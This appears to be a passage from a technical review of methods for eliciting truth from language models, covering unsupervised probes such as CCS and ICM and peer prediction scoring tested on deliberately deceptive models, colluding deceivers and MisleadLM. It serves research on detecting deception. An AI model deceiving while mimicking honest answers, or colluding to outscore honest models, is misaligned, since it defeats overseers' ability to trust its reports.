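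The methods failed in different ways. CCS tended to separate arithmetic from politics, an obvious difference between the examples that has nothing to do with truth. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, and this mistake might be less common with questions that look more alike. Bootstrapping distinguished correct from incorrect arithmetic quite well, but it marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Its labels therefore followed truth on the arithmetic questions and political opinion on the political ones, with high confidence in both cases.

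ICM could plausibly make the same mistake. It gives every example a definite label, with no option for "neither". Its score also increases with the probability the model assigns to each label given the others, so it would favour a labelling that sorts opinions neatly by party over one whose labels are harder to predict. Looking for labels with low probabilities would not reveal the mistake, because a neat political pattern would make those probabilities high.

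### Ensembles and easy examples

Canavan and colleagues tested two possible remedies. The first was to combine 128 or 256 probes into an ensemble, in the hope that at least some would follow truth even if the most salient feature was something else. The probes were either random directions or the main directions found by PCA. One way of weighting them, based on consensus, added one probe at a time and reversed any probe that disagreed with the ensemble so far on most examples.

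The other remedy is to add labelled easy examples, so that the unsupervised part finds salient features in the hard data and the labels help choose between them. Canavan and colleagues did this by training a single probe on both the CCS loss and the labelled comparisons of numbers. They also combined this with the first remedy by giving more weight in the ensemble to probes that did well on the easy examples.

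Both remedies helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. The PCA ensembles that labelled the political statements by accuracy still failed to label the news comments by sexual explicitness. Consensus can also make the problem worse, because if most of the probes partly follow the same unwanted feature, combining them strengthens its influence.

Labelled examples should in principle work better because they bring in information from outside the model, but they help only if they include cases where the unwanted feature and truth differ. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), models answered allies truthfully and rivals falsely. A probe trained with correct labels on conversations with allies couldn't distinguish the truth from the answer the model was supposed to give, because the two were always the same. On conversations with rivals, it ranked true above false only 0.6% of the time. When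 the training data also included labelled conversations with rivals, the figure was 100%. The mixed training set was about twice as large, but too little data would more likely make a probe unreliable than reverse its rankings almost completely.

Comparisons of numbers contain no professors, political parties or malware, so training a probe on them can't teach it to ignore any of these. Someone who knows about a particular distraction can add labelled examples in which it suggests the wrong answer. This is easy when the distraction is a professor's opinion about arithmetic, but much harder when it is a mistaken belief that the people writing the labels also hold. A commenter on the post by Shrivastava and colleagues adds that training on easy examples doesn't work very well in practice if the hard data are different enough.

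Other technical fixes have had limited success. Canavan and colleagues tried Cluster-Norm, a 2024 method by Laurito and colleagues that clusters the activations and subtracts each cluster's average, which should reduce the influence of salient features such as the professor's opinion. It made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA in the professor test. Schouten and Bloem replaced the CCS loss with a calculation that finds directions in which the two texts of a pair differ a lot relative to what they have in common. It was about as accurate as CCS and didn't depend on a random starting point. It can also show when a dataset fails to isolate a single contrasting feature, which is where CCS tends to be unreliable, but it doesn't identify which feature is truth.

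### Why nobody notices

Canavan and colleagues call these failures silent. Unsupervised methods are most useful when there are no reference answers, but then nobody can calculate the labels' accuracy. The user can still check the labels' consistency and the model's confidence, but labels that follow political leaning can do well on both. Good results on GSM8K don't help much, because truth may be the most salient feature in arithmetic but not in the data that matter. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to find AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the method failed, the failure might remain hidden until it had serious consequences.

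Checking a few labels by hand can fail to show that they follow something other than truth. Suppose they follow what a human expert would believe, and the expert is right about most things. The expert will agree with every label, including the wrong ones. Only someone who knows more than the expert could find the errors.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest testing methods on modified prompts, as they did with Alice. If a user adds an opinion to each prompt at random, good labels should agree with it about half the time. A much higher or lower rate would show that the labels depend on the opinion, even if nobody knows the correct answers. This check only detects distractions that the user has thought of and can add at random. Political leaning is part of what a statement says, so it is much harder to vary on its own. It may also be correlated with accuracy in real data, which would make a correlation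 between the labels and political leaning hard to interpret.

Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets that contain the difficulties of real applications. This could encourage developers to focus on passing the tests rather than solving the problem. A commenter on the reanalysis by Shrivastava and colleagues worried that developers would add just enough training examples to pass the latest benchmark and then stop. The reply was that a technique that solved 90% of the problem on a range of realistic tests, including tests built by other people, would still be worth using where a partial solution helps.

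In the discussion of ICM's announcement, an otherwise enthusiastic researcher described the case that matters most, in which an AI system knows very well what people want to hear but believes something else. The professor test is a mild version of this case. Canavan and colleagues didn't test systems that might deliberately interfere with attempts to find out what they know.

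## How peer prediction scores one model's answer by another's

Peer prediction addresses the possibility that a model knows the answer but gives a different one. The methods described so far look for truth in whatever labels or activations a model produces. Peer prediction instead tries to reward honest answers more than dishonest ones, even though nobody can check either.

### The score

In the version by Qiu and colleagues, several models, called participants, answer the same question. Each participant takes a turn as the source, and the others take turns as its target. A separate model, the expert, predicts the target's answer twice, once without the source's answer and once with it. The source's score is

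log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer),

where both probabilities come from the expert.

In the pencil problem, suppose the target answers 5 and a small expert that struggles with the sum gives that answer a probability of 0.2. If an honest source explains that 40 pencils went to the friends and Arnel kept ten, the expert might raise the probability to 0.6. The source then earns log(0.6 / 0.2), or about +1.10. A misleading source that ignores the ten pencils might lower the probability to 0.1 and earn log(0.1 / 0.2), or about −0.69. A source that writes nothing useful leaves the probability at 0.2 and earns zero. All three scores can be computed without knowing that 5 is correct.

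An honest source can still score poorly on a particular question. If the target had left out the ten pencils and answered 4, the honest explanation could have made that answer look less likely. The method therefore relies on total scores over many targets, experts and questions. As printed, Qiu and colleagues' main algorithm also lets each participant serve as its own target, which would mostly reward answers to which the expert assigns low probability. Their proofs exclude these pairs.

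The expert's prompt describes two students, Alice (the source) and Bob (the target), who answer questions without seeing each other's work. It shows three earlier questions with both students' answers, so the expert can learn how Bob tends to answer. It then gives the new question with Alice's answer, and the software computes the probability that the expert would write Bob's answer word for word. A second prompt leaves Alice out to provide a baseline. The answers include the reasoning and typically run to 300–1,000 words, so most of the score comes from the reasoning. A source could therefore gain by helping the expert predict the target's wording or layout as well as its conclusion.

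Qiu and colleagues explain that a well-informed source can teach the expert to predict a less informed target, but not the other way round. The score itself is symmetric. By Bayes' rule, seeing answer A raises the probability of answer B by the same factor as seeing B raises the probability of A. An expert whose probabilities obeyed this rule would give two participants identical scores on every question, even if one of them always lied. Lying would lower the liar's score, which is what matters for incentives, but it would lower the honest participant's score just as much. With only two participants, any difference between their scores must come from inconsistencies in the expert's probabilities or differences between the two prompts. With three or more, a lone liar can score lower than the others because the honest answers predict one another better than they predict the lie.

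### Why the expert should report its real probabilities

All of this depends on the expert's probabilities. In the theory, the expert also receives a score for each of its two predictions under the logarithmic scoring rule, equal to the log of the probability it gave to the target's actual answer.

Suppose the expert believes that the target will answer 5 with probability 0.6. If it reports a probability q, its expected score is 0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q). The slope of this function is 0.6/q − 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.6. A simpler rule that paid the expert the probability itself would encourage it to exaggerate:

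| Reported probability | Expected log score | Expected score under the simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | −0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | −0.98 | 0.58 |
| 1 | −∞ | 0.60 |

A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting one's real belief is the only way to get the highest expected score. The logarithmic rule is one example, and Miller and colleagues describe two others, the quadratic and spherical rules. The logarithmic rule suits language models because it requires only the probability of the answer the target gave. The other two also require the probabilities of all the other answers it could have given.

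If the expert's probabilities are accurate, the logarithmic rule also makes the source's average score equal to the mutual information between the two answers. *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) explains that this is useful because garbling either answer can't increase their mutual information. Under any proper rule, the source can't raise its average score by garbling its own answer, but under most of them it might score higher if the target garbled its answer.

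One drawback is that the penalty has no limit. The expert loses 6.9 points for an answer to which it gave a probability of 0.001, so a few surprising answers can outweigh many ordinary predictions.

Qiu and colleagues used existing small models as experts and relied on their probabilities without training them on these scores, reasoning that weaker models tend not to be deceptive. There is some reason to expect a language model's probabilities to be reasonable without such training, because pre-training uses the logarithmic rule to reward accurate predictions of the next token. Later training as an assistant can distort these probabilities.

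### Where earlier mechanisms got the probabilities

Before language models, someone had to supply the probabilities that link one person's answer to another's. In the 2005 mechanism by Miller and colleagues, the organiser knows them in advance. In their example, half of all products are good, and buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. The organiser uses these figures to forecast the next report from each one. The forecast chance of a good report is 71% after a good report and 54% after a bad one. A buyer who had a bad experience has an expected log score of −0.69 for reporting it honestly, compared with −0.75 for lying. The buyer doesn't have to calculate any of this but must trust the organiser to do it correctly.

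In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian Truth Serum. As Schoenebeck and Yu describe it, participants give their own answer and forecast how common each answer will be. They earn one score for the forecast and another for choosing an answer that is more common than others forecast. If 40% of people say yes and the forecast was 25%, the second score is log(0.40 / 0.25), or 0.47, for a yes and log(0.60 / 0.75), or −0.22, for a no. People usually expect their own opinion to be more common than others expect it to be, so they expect their honest answer to score well. Prelec's guarantee requires infinitely many participants whose opinions all relate to the facts in the same way. The later "surprisingly popular" rule for choosing answers uses a similar comparison.

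Multi-task mechanisms avoid forecasts by comparing two people's answers to many similar questions. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) does this with the determinant of a matrix that records how often each pair of answers occurs. Suppose two people both say yes to 40% of the questions, both say no to 40%, and disagree in each direction on 10%. The determinant is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. If one person gives the opposite of their honest answer 20% of the time, the determinant falls to 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. If that person always says yes, it falls to zero.

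The factor of 0.6 depends only on that person's own strategy, so no strategy earns more than honesty, whatever the other person does. This is a stronger guarantee than one that requires the other person to be honest too. On average, the payment is proportional to the square of the determinant. Reversing every answer changes only the determinant's sign, so it earns as much as honesty.

Kong's method needs only twice as many questions as there are answer options, so four yes-or-no questions or eight questions with four options each. By contrast, *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that no fixed number of questions gives an exactly unbiased estimate of mutual information, because its formula isn't a polynomial. But Kong assumes that the questions look alike in advance and that each person follows the same strategy on all of them. The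 method also becomes impractical for free-form answers, where the number of options is enormous. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* applies a determinant-based score to language models that act as judges, where the small set of possible verdicts makes the score easier to use.

The roles of expert, target and source come from a mechanism by Schoenebeck and Yu that needs only one question and three people. In their example, three friends watch a political debate, and the organiser asks who won. One friend (the expert) forecasts the answer of another (the target) before and after seeing the answer of the third (the source). The friends can have different political leanings, and the organiser doesn't need to know what they are. Qiu and colleagues use a language model as the expert, which can assign a probability to any text.

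### Answers that carry no information

Honest reporting may be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy, without being the highest-scoring one. In the product example, if all buyers report a good experience whatever happened, each scores log 0.71, or −0.34, while the average under honest reporting is −0.63. A lone buyer who reported a bad experience would score −0.62, so these uninformative reports are also an equilibrium.

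People do find such equilibria. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment, led by Alice Gao, in which people recruited online played a simple version of the game and could see their potential earnings. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than honest ones. People with no incentive to be truthful were more truthful than these players. But the game was unusually easy to work out, and other experiments have found honest reporting.

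Later mechanisms subtract the agreement that would occur without any information. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh's 2013 multi-task mechanism rewards two people for agreeing on a shared question, minus the rate at which their answers match across different questions. If both always say yes, they earn 1 − 1 = 0. If each says yes half the time and they agree on 80% of shared questions, they earn 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The score for language models makes the same correction by subtracting the log of the baseline probability. Once the expert has learned that the target always gives the same answer, no source can improve the prediction.

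This correction lowers the score for uninformative answers, but they can still form an equilibrium. If the target always answers yes, an honest source scores zero, the same as any other source. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that these mechanisms can reward only coordination, not accuracy.

They also identify a more serious problem. People can coordinate on information that is easy to get but unrelated to what the organiser wants to know. Suppose two students grade essays as pass or fail. If they read carefully, they each pass half the essays and agree on 80%. If they instead pass every essay longer than five pages, which is half of them, they always agree. The mutual information between their grades is 0.19 nats if they read carefully and 0.69 nats if they count pages, which is also less work. Subtracting the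 baseline doesn't help because the page count varies from essay to essay.

Gao and colleagues prove that if a peer prediction mechanism has only the reports and no prior knowledge of how the useful information is distributed, it can't guarantee that honest, careful reporting is the best equilibrium for everyone. Such a mechanism can't distinguish the information it is supposed to elicit from other information the participants share. Language models could coordinate on that other information without communicating.

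### Two theorems about honest answers

Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems about their method. They assume each participant has a private answer, which it would give if it were honest. A dishonest strategy is a rule that replaces this answer with something else.

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they agree on how probable every combination of private answers is. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium. The proof compares an honest source with a lying one when everyone else is honest. A lie leads the expert to the forecast that would suit a different private answer, instead of the best forecast the source's information allows. The average log score after an honest answer minus the average after a lie is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which can't be negative.

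The theorem also states that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher average score. For participants, this follows from the data processing inequality, because replacing private answers according to some rule can't increase the mutual information between them. The proof considers only strategies that depend on the private answer, so the theorem doesn't contradict the result about essays. A student who counts an essay's pages instead of judging its quality is using other information. Similarly, a language model sees the whole question and could base its answer on any part of it.

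The claim about the highest score fails for experts, and the proof doesn't cover them. Suppose the target is equally likely to say yes or no, and the expert can predict its answer with 90% accuracy after seeing the source's answer. On average, the source scores 0.37 and the expert −1.02. If all participants always said yes, both would score zero, which is the highest score an expert can get. To keep constant answers from raising the total, Schoenebeck and Yu subtract three times the log of the baseline probability when computing the source's score. The total is then twice the mutual information, or 0.74 here, and constant answers would reduce it to zero. Qiu and colleagues drop the factor of three to make the scores more stable, and acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee about the total. Losing the guarantee matters little as long as nobody trains the experts on their scores.

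For language models, a shared prior would mean that a tiny expert and a participant hundreds of times its size have the same expectations about which models make which mistakes. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using the method. Their second theorem therefore allows priors to differ, provided that all models draw them independently from the same population and that the differences are limited. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium. With probability at least 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε by lying alone, if the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

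[16(I₀ + L₀) / ε] × log[(I₀ + L₀) / ε + |A| / δ].

Here I₀ is the most that one model's answer can change the log probability of another's, L₀ is the most that two models' log probabilities for the same answer can differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. The idea is that a lie designed to exploit one expert's peculiar expectations won't work on a large and varied group.

The theorem requires a very large number of participants and experts. If no model ever gives any of four options a probability below 1%, I₀ and L₀ could each be as high as log 97, or about 4.6. Limiting the gain from lying to 0.1 with 95% probability would then take about 7,500 participants and as many experts. If the answers could be any text of up to about 1,000 characters, the requirement would be about 7 million, even with the same values of I₀ and L₀. One step in the proof has ε² where the theorem has ε, and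 using ε² would make these numbers larger. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so honest answers could still score best with far fewer models, but the theorem can't explain good results with only a handful.

Variety is also hard to achieve with language models because many are trained on the same web pages or on each other's output. Choosing experts that are much weaker than the participants makes it less plausible that both come from the same population. The second theorem also doesn't establish that honesty yields higher scores than other equilibria.

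Both theorems are about average scores, but Qiu and colleagues train by comparing only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question. An approach that usually scores slightly higher but occasionally much lower could win most of these comparisons and still have a worse average. Miller and colleagues describe a similar problem with risk-averse people, who may not answer honestly under an ordinary scoring rule because they don't simply maximise their average payment.

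### From honest answers to true ones

In this literature, telling the truth means reporting one's own view, and neither theorem refers to the correct answer. The economists wanted methods that would also work for questions of opinion, which may have no correct answer. In Kong's examples, people say whether they like certain fast-food restaurants, and the three friends only have to say who they think won the debate.

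On factual questions, the score therefore also rewards honest reports of mistaken judgments. Suppose two models each judge half of a set of claims true and agree on 80% of the set. If one of them judges a particular false claim true, it earns 0.19 on average for reporting that judgment and −0.64 for reporting the opposite, which is the correct answer. Both averages would be the same if the claim were true.

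Honesty leads to truth only if the models' private answers are mostly correct. For the score to reward knowledge as well, those answers must also be roughly conditionally independent given the truth. Otherwise, a source can score higher by matching the target's mistakes than by answering correctly. Suppose half the claims are true and the target judges 80% of them correctly, with mistakes equally common on true and false claims. A source that always gave the correct answer would score 0.19 on average, while one that reproduced the target's answers, including its mistakes, would score 0.69. The theorems don't cover this problem because they treat the private answers as fixed, but training can change what a model believes.

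Miller and colleagues discuss the same problem in an organisation where employees have their own view of a plan and some idea of what the boss thinks. If the boss's opinion determines their pay, they become yes-men, at least in part, and no scoring rule can separate their own view from their guess about the boss. A language model also has a good deal of information about what other language models are likely to say.

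When a model is right and the others are wrong, its score depends on whether the expert captures how their answers are related. In the puzzle about the rolling circle, the answer 4 can help predict that others will say 3, but only if the expert takes into account that people who solve the puzzle are usually outnumbered by people who don't. An expert that assumes students will agree would assign 3 a lower probability after seeing 4, and the source would lose points for its correct answer.

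Gao and colleagues recommend comparing some of the reports with trusted ones, such as a teaching assistant's grades. They compared two ways of paying students when no trusted grade is available, either by peer prediction or with a fixed amount whatever the student reports. The fixed payment needs fewer trusted grades to encourage honest, careful work, because peer prediction rewards students for agreeing even when they all judge essays by length, and the trusted grades have to outweigh that reward. This result held for every applicable peer prediction mechanism they knew of. Their remedy works only where someone can provide trusted answers.

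## Peer prediction tested on language models

The theorems about peer prediction guarantee little for a few off-the-shelf models, so only experiments can show whether the score works. Qiu and colleagues tested it as a reward for training a model to be truthful and as a way to tell honest models from deceptive ones.

### Repairing a deceptive model

The training experiment used 37,079 questions from existing benchmarks in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. Qiu and colleagues reworded the multiple-choice questions so models had to write out their answers, and used the ground-truth labels only to measure accuracy. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate.

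To reverse the damage, they had four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answer the questions, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has about a sixtieth as many parameters. They paired high- and low-scoring answers to the same question and used the 120,000 pairs for direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to write the other. The damaged model regained most of its lost accuracy. It regained less when a language model rated the answers from 1 to 10 instead, even one with 7 billion parameters.

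This is a good result for such a small expert, but the conditions were favourable. Three of the four participants were honest, so many of the preferred answers probably came from undamaged copies of the same model. Training on the same kind of pairs made little difference to an ordinary Llama model, which suggests the reward restored truthfulness without adding knowledge. The pairs were also made before training began, so the model could not try out answers that might exploit the expert's weaknesses, as it could in reinforcement learning.

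### Weak experts and strong participants

In the evaluation experiments, the participants in each test were copies of one model with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and only their prompts differed. The deceptive copies had instructions to write false but extremely convincing answers, and a filter removed any admission that an answer was false. Qiu and colleagues then measured how well the scores predicted which copies were honest, using experts with 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

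The scores predicted honesty better when the expert was much weaker than the participants, including when the participants were more than 100 times its size. By contrast, a judge's ratings were worse than random guesses when the deceptive models were 5–20 times its size. Adding participants or experts also made peer prediction more reliable.

Qiu and colleagues explain the advantage of weak experts by comparing the expert to a juror who has to predict the answer of a defendant (the target) after hearing from an informant (the source). A juror who can't work out the answer alone has to rely on the informant, and so has more to gain from what the informant says. If the expert already gives the target's answer a probability of 0.9, even a perfect source can score only log(1/0.9), or 0.11, compared with up to 1.61 if the expert starts at 0.2. A weak expert is also easier to mislead, so a deceptive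 source can lose more.

This explanation requires the expert to understand the source's answer well enough to use it. A model with 135 million parameters probably can't follow much of the reasoning about law or physics. It may instead assign higher probability to target answers that repeat facts and phrases from the source's answer. That could still separate honest answers from deceptive ones, because honest answers tend to contain the same facts while lies can differ. It would stop working if the deceptive answers contained the same lie.

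Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the score only measures similarity to an honest majority. They found the same trend when the participants came from different model families and when equal numbers were honest and deceptive. These results count against a simple majority effect, but they don't rule out similarity as an explanation, since honest models from different families can still resemble one another by giving the same correct answer.

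A model prompted to lie is also a rather artificial test, so Qiu and colleagues tested MisleadLM, a version of Llama 2 7B from earlier work that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. Weak experts again did better than strong ones at distinguishing it from honest models. However, MisleadLM had learned to convince human raters. A model trained against the peer prediction score instead might deceive in ways the expert would miss.

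### Subjects and experts that give poor results

Most of these tests were about detecting deliberate deception, but a user may also want to know which of several honest answers is correct. With Llama 3.1 models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters as participants and Mistral 7B as the expert, the larger models usually scored higher. Across models and domains, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.50. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

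Qiu and colleagues suspect that peer prediction works better in science and mathematics because models' prior expectations differ less there. Written reasoning may also help, because a correct calculation gives the expert several steps that are likely to reappear in another correct answer.

Even a high correlation across domains doesn't mean that the score can identify the right answer to a single question. Some domains may simply have easier questions and more predictable answers. Qiu and colleagues also measured the correlation between the score of each answer and whether it was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

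| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| 360 million | 0.098 | −0.014 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.195 | −0.024 |
| 1 billion | 0.046 | 0.120 |
| 3 billion | −0.042 | 0.185 |
| 7 billion | −0.160 | 0.238 |

Peer prediction did better than the judge with small models and worse with large ones. The best judge also beat the best expert, so a trustworthy 7B judge, if one was available, would have been the better choice for evaluating these participants.

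Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a binary label. This can explain only a small part of the shortfall, because the correlation would still be about 0.80 if scores followed a bell curve and perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. It also can't explain why the correlation was negative with the 7B expert.

One possible reason is that a strong expert already gives correct answers a high probability. Suppose it gives the right answer to the pencil problem, 5, a probability of 0.9 and the wrong answer, 4, a probability of 0.02. A correct source that raises the probability of 5 to 0.95 scores 0.05 if the target answers 5. A mistaken source that raises the probability of 4 to 0.2 scores 2.3 if the target also answers 4. Shared mistakes can therefore score higher than correct answers.

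In another set of tests, larger experts weren't consistently better at rewarding honesty. Each of six models appeared as a pair of participants, one honest and one deceptive. With a Qwen2.5 expert of 0.5 billion parameters, the honest participant scored higher on an average of 73% of questions. The averages for the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions were 72%, 58% and 74%. With the 3B expert and a pair of Qwen2.5 7B participants, the honest one scored higher on only 44% of questions, which is worse than chance.

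With only two participants, a consistent expert would give both the same score, so these results must come from quirks of the expert or the set-up, not from the mechanism in the theorems. The quirks may still be useful, but it is hard to predict which experts' quirks will favour honesty.

Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with golden labels and keeping the one that works best. This is sensible, since the choice of expert can reverse the result, but it means the method still needs some reference answers. An expert that does well on questions people can check might also do badly on questions they can't.

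### When most participants deceive

Since the theorems cover only the case where one participant lies, Qiu and colleagues also tested four copies of Llama 3.1 8B with one, two or three of them deceiving. With Mistral 7B as the expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants. When two or three were deceptive, they scored higher than the honest ones.

SmolLM-360M did better as the expert. Honest participants still scored higher than deceptive ones when half the group was deceptive, and the results were mixed when three of the four were. Qiu and colleagues also calculated how a participant's score would change if it switched between honesty and deception while the others stayed the same. With the smaller expert, being honest gave a participant a higher score on average in every group. This result is encouraging for a method that rewards each model for improving its own score.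 But the training pairs compare the answers of different participants, so deceivers who outscored honest models would still supply the preferred answers.

The deceivers in this test had the same instructions but didn't coordinate their answers. Deliberate collusion would be a harder test. If three participants all claimed there were 4 pencils in each box and gave the same false explanation, their answers would predict one another very well. Qiu and colleagues regard protection against collusion as an open problem and suggest looking for guarantees like those in fault-tolerant computing, where a system has to keep working even if some of its parts send false messages.

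### Peer Elicitation Games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* applies peer prediction to short verdicts instead of long answers. One model answers multiple-choice questions, and three discriminator models, each with about 7 billion parameters, mark its answers correct or incorrect. The method splits a batch of eight questions into two halves and computes Kong's determinant for two discriminators' verdicts on each half. It then rewards the two discriminators with the product of the two determinants.

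Over ten rounds, the method shifts each discriminator's probabilities towards verdicts that earn more, without changing the model's weights. The majority verdict then determines the final answer. The table compares its accuracy with that of the best discriminator at the start and the best of four other methods, which also used majority votes:

| Benchmark | Best discriminator at the start | Best other method | Peer Elicitation Games |
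|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 62.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The method beat the other voting methods by 9 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on MMLU. Two of the three discriminators were much weaker than the third, which put ordinary votes at a disadvantage. The method beat the best discriminator alone by 4 and 8 points. On MMLU, the discriminators started at 42%, 46% and 63% and all ended at 68–69%. On GPQA, the final accuracy was no better than guessing among the four options.

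The discriminators could still agree on a wrong answer after the updates. In one batch, the answering model gave a mouse running from a coyote as an example of learned behaviour. All three discriminators accepted this before the updates, and two still accepted it afterwards.

The supporting theory assumes that the discriminators' judgements are conditionally independent because each model processes its input separately. But one discriminator was the same Qwen model that wrote the answers, and another was derived from a Qwen model, so they may well share mistakes. Reversed verdicts would also receive the same reward as honest ones, so the method has to keep the discriminators close to their starting behaviour, which it assumes is roughly truthful. It may therefore be unsuitable for models that start out deceptive.

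Rewards from batches of eight are also noisy. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) explains that honest reports can earn a negative score by chance under this kind of mechanism, so they can do worse than giving the same report every time. A discriminator that accepted every answer would always get a reward of zero. If two honest discriminators each accepted half the answers and agreed on 80% of them, their reward would be negative in about 8% of batches and zero in another 42%.

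### Peer-Predictive Self-Training

In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train three models, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters, together on mathematics problems. The models answer each problem in turn, and each receives the earlier answers. The last answer serves as a reference for the others.

Each earlier response gets a peer prediction score r, the pointwise mutual information between that response and the reference, with the model that wrote the response acting as its own expert. Training then minimises

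σ(−r/3) × [−log p(the model's own response)],

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1.

The second factor makes the model more likely to write the same response again, and the first determines how strongly. The weight is 0.12 for a response that makes the reference much more probable (r = 6) and 0.88 for one that makes it much less probable (r = −6). The printed rule therefore reinforces the response that makes the reference less probable about seven times as strongly.

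This doesn't match the rationale Feng and colleagues give, which is that a poorly aligned response should lead to a larger update that pushes the model towards the group's answer. That would make sense if the model were learning to write the reference, but in the printed rule it learns to write its own response. A weight that increased with r would also fit the aim better. The software may differ from the printed rule, or the improvement may come from another part of the method.

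At least two other parts of the method could help. The last model in the sequence trains on the reference at full weight, and the order changes between rounds, so different models take this position. The other models, except the first, train on responses they wrote after seeing another model's answer. Both steps could spread correct answers between models even without the score. The weighting may also do less harm than it seems, because r is small when a model already gives the reference a high probability from the problem alone, so some of the responses with large weights may be correct answers to easy problems.

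The average gains were 3.0 percentage points on simultaneous equations, 2.2 on numerical problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, and 4.3 on arithmetic word problems. The method did better than training each model on its own answers in all nine comparisons, and better than training on majority answers. Some of the differences were small. For example, Gemma 2 2B reached 23.9% on MATH-500, compared with 23.2% for ordinary self-training, while results varied by more than a point between random seeds. None of these comparisons used the shared answers with equal or reversed weights, so it is unclear whether peer prediction contributed to the gains.

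Feng and colleagues expect the reference to be useful because groups often do better than individuals, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. Before training, a majority vote among the three models was 25.8% accurate on MATH-500, compared with 32.6% for Qwen2.5 1.5B alone. The reference may be more accurate than a vote because the last model can read the other solutions, but the published comparisons don't include the reference's accuracy.

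They also prove that the models' abilities converge, assuming that a model improves whenever the group's signal is stronger than the model, and that the signal grows stronger as long as at least one model has some ability. Under these assumptions every model eventually becomes perfect, but in the experiments the gains began to level off within five rounds, so the theorem is weak support for the method.

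The models trained on the problems from the test benchmarks, though without the answers. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and list new problems as future work. Their comparisons with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are harder to interpret, because those methods used a different set of training problems.

### Judging reviews without reference answers

Peer prediction may be especially useful for written judgements such as reviews, which have no ground-truth labels. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) scored reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. A language model first rewrote each review in a standard form to reduce the effect of style. The score was the log probability that Llama 2 70B gave to one review after seeing another of the same paper. In a second version, the model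 also saw the paper's abstract, so repeating the abstract added little to a review's score.

Replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 lowered the average score by 2.9 points, and replacing it with one by GPT-3.5 lowered it by 10.0. When the predicting model had the abstract, the drops were 5.4 and 9.2. The individual differences had a standard deviation of about 20 points without the abstract and 14 with it. If they followed a bell curve, a human review would score higher than GPT-4's only about 56% of the time, or 64% with the abstract. The score is therefore better suited to comparing large groups of reviews than to rewarding individual reviewers. Human reviews may also have scored higher partly because they resembled one another, since all the reviews to be predicted were written by people.

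In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) subtracted the baseline log probability to get the same kind of score as Qiu and colleagues. They compared the scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews. The rank correlation was 0.43, or 0.48 when the model was also given a summary of the work under review. GPT-4o, used as a judge, did slightly better, at 0.54.

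However, the judge was easier to manipulate. When Xu and colleagues replaced human reviews with ones that Claude 3 Sonnet had written from the abstract alone, GPT-4o's ratings rose by 0.72 standard deviations, while the peer prediction score fell by 0.19, or by 0.57 when it took the abstract into account. Adding meaningless sentences also raised the judge's ratings slightly but not the peer prediction score. Changing the evaluating model from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B barely changed the ranking of the models that wrote reviews, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two rankings.

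The score rewards different things depending on which shared information the user excludes. Several large models outscored human reviewers when the evaluator had only the abstract, but human reviewers came first once it also had the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated. Xu and colleagues think the models had gained points by repeating the authors' statements. They also warn that GPT-4o might unfairly get the highest score if it wrote all the reference reviews.

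A newer method doesn't need token probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask a language model whether two responses are about the same source, such as a document. They add the shares of matching and mismatched pairs that the model correctly identifies, then subtract 1. If it correctly identifies 80% of the matching pairs and 70% of the mismatched ones, the score is 0.5. Unlike a log probability, this score has fixed limits, so a few surprising responses can't dominate it.

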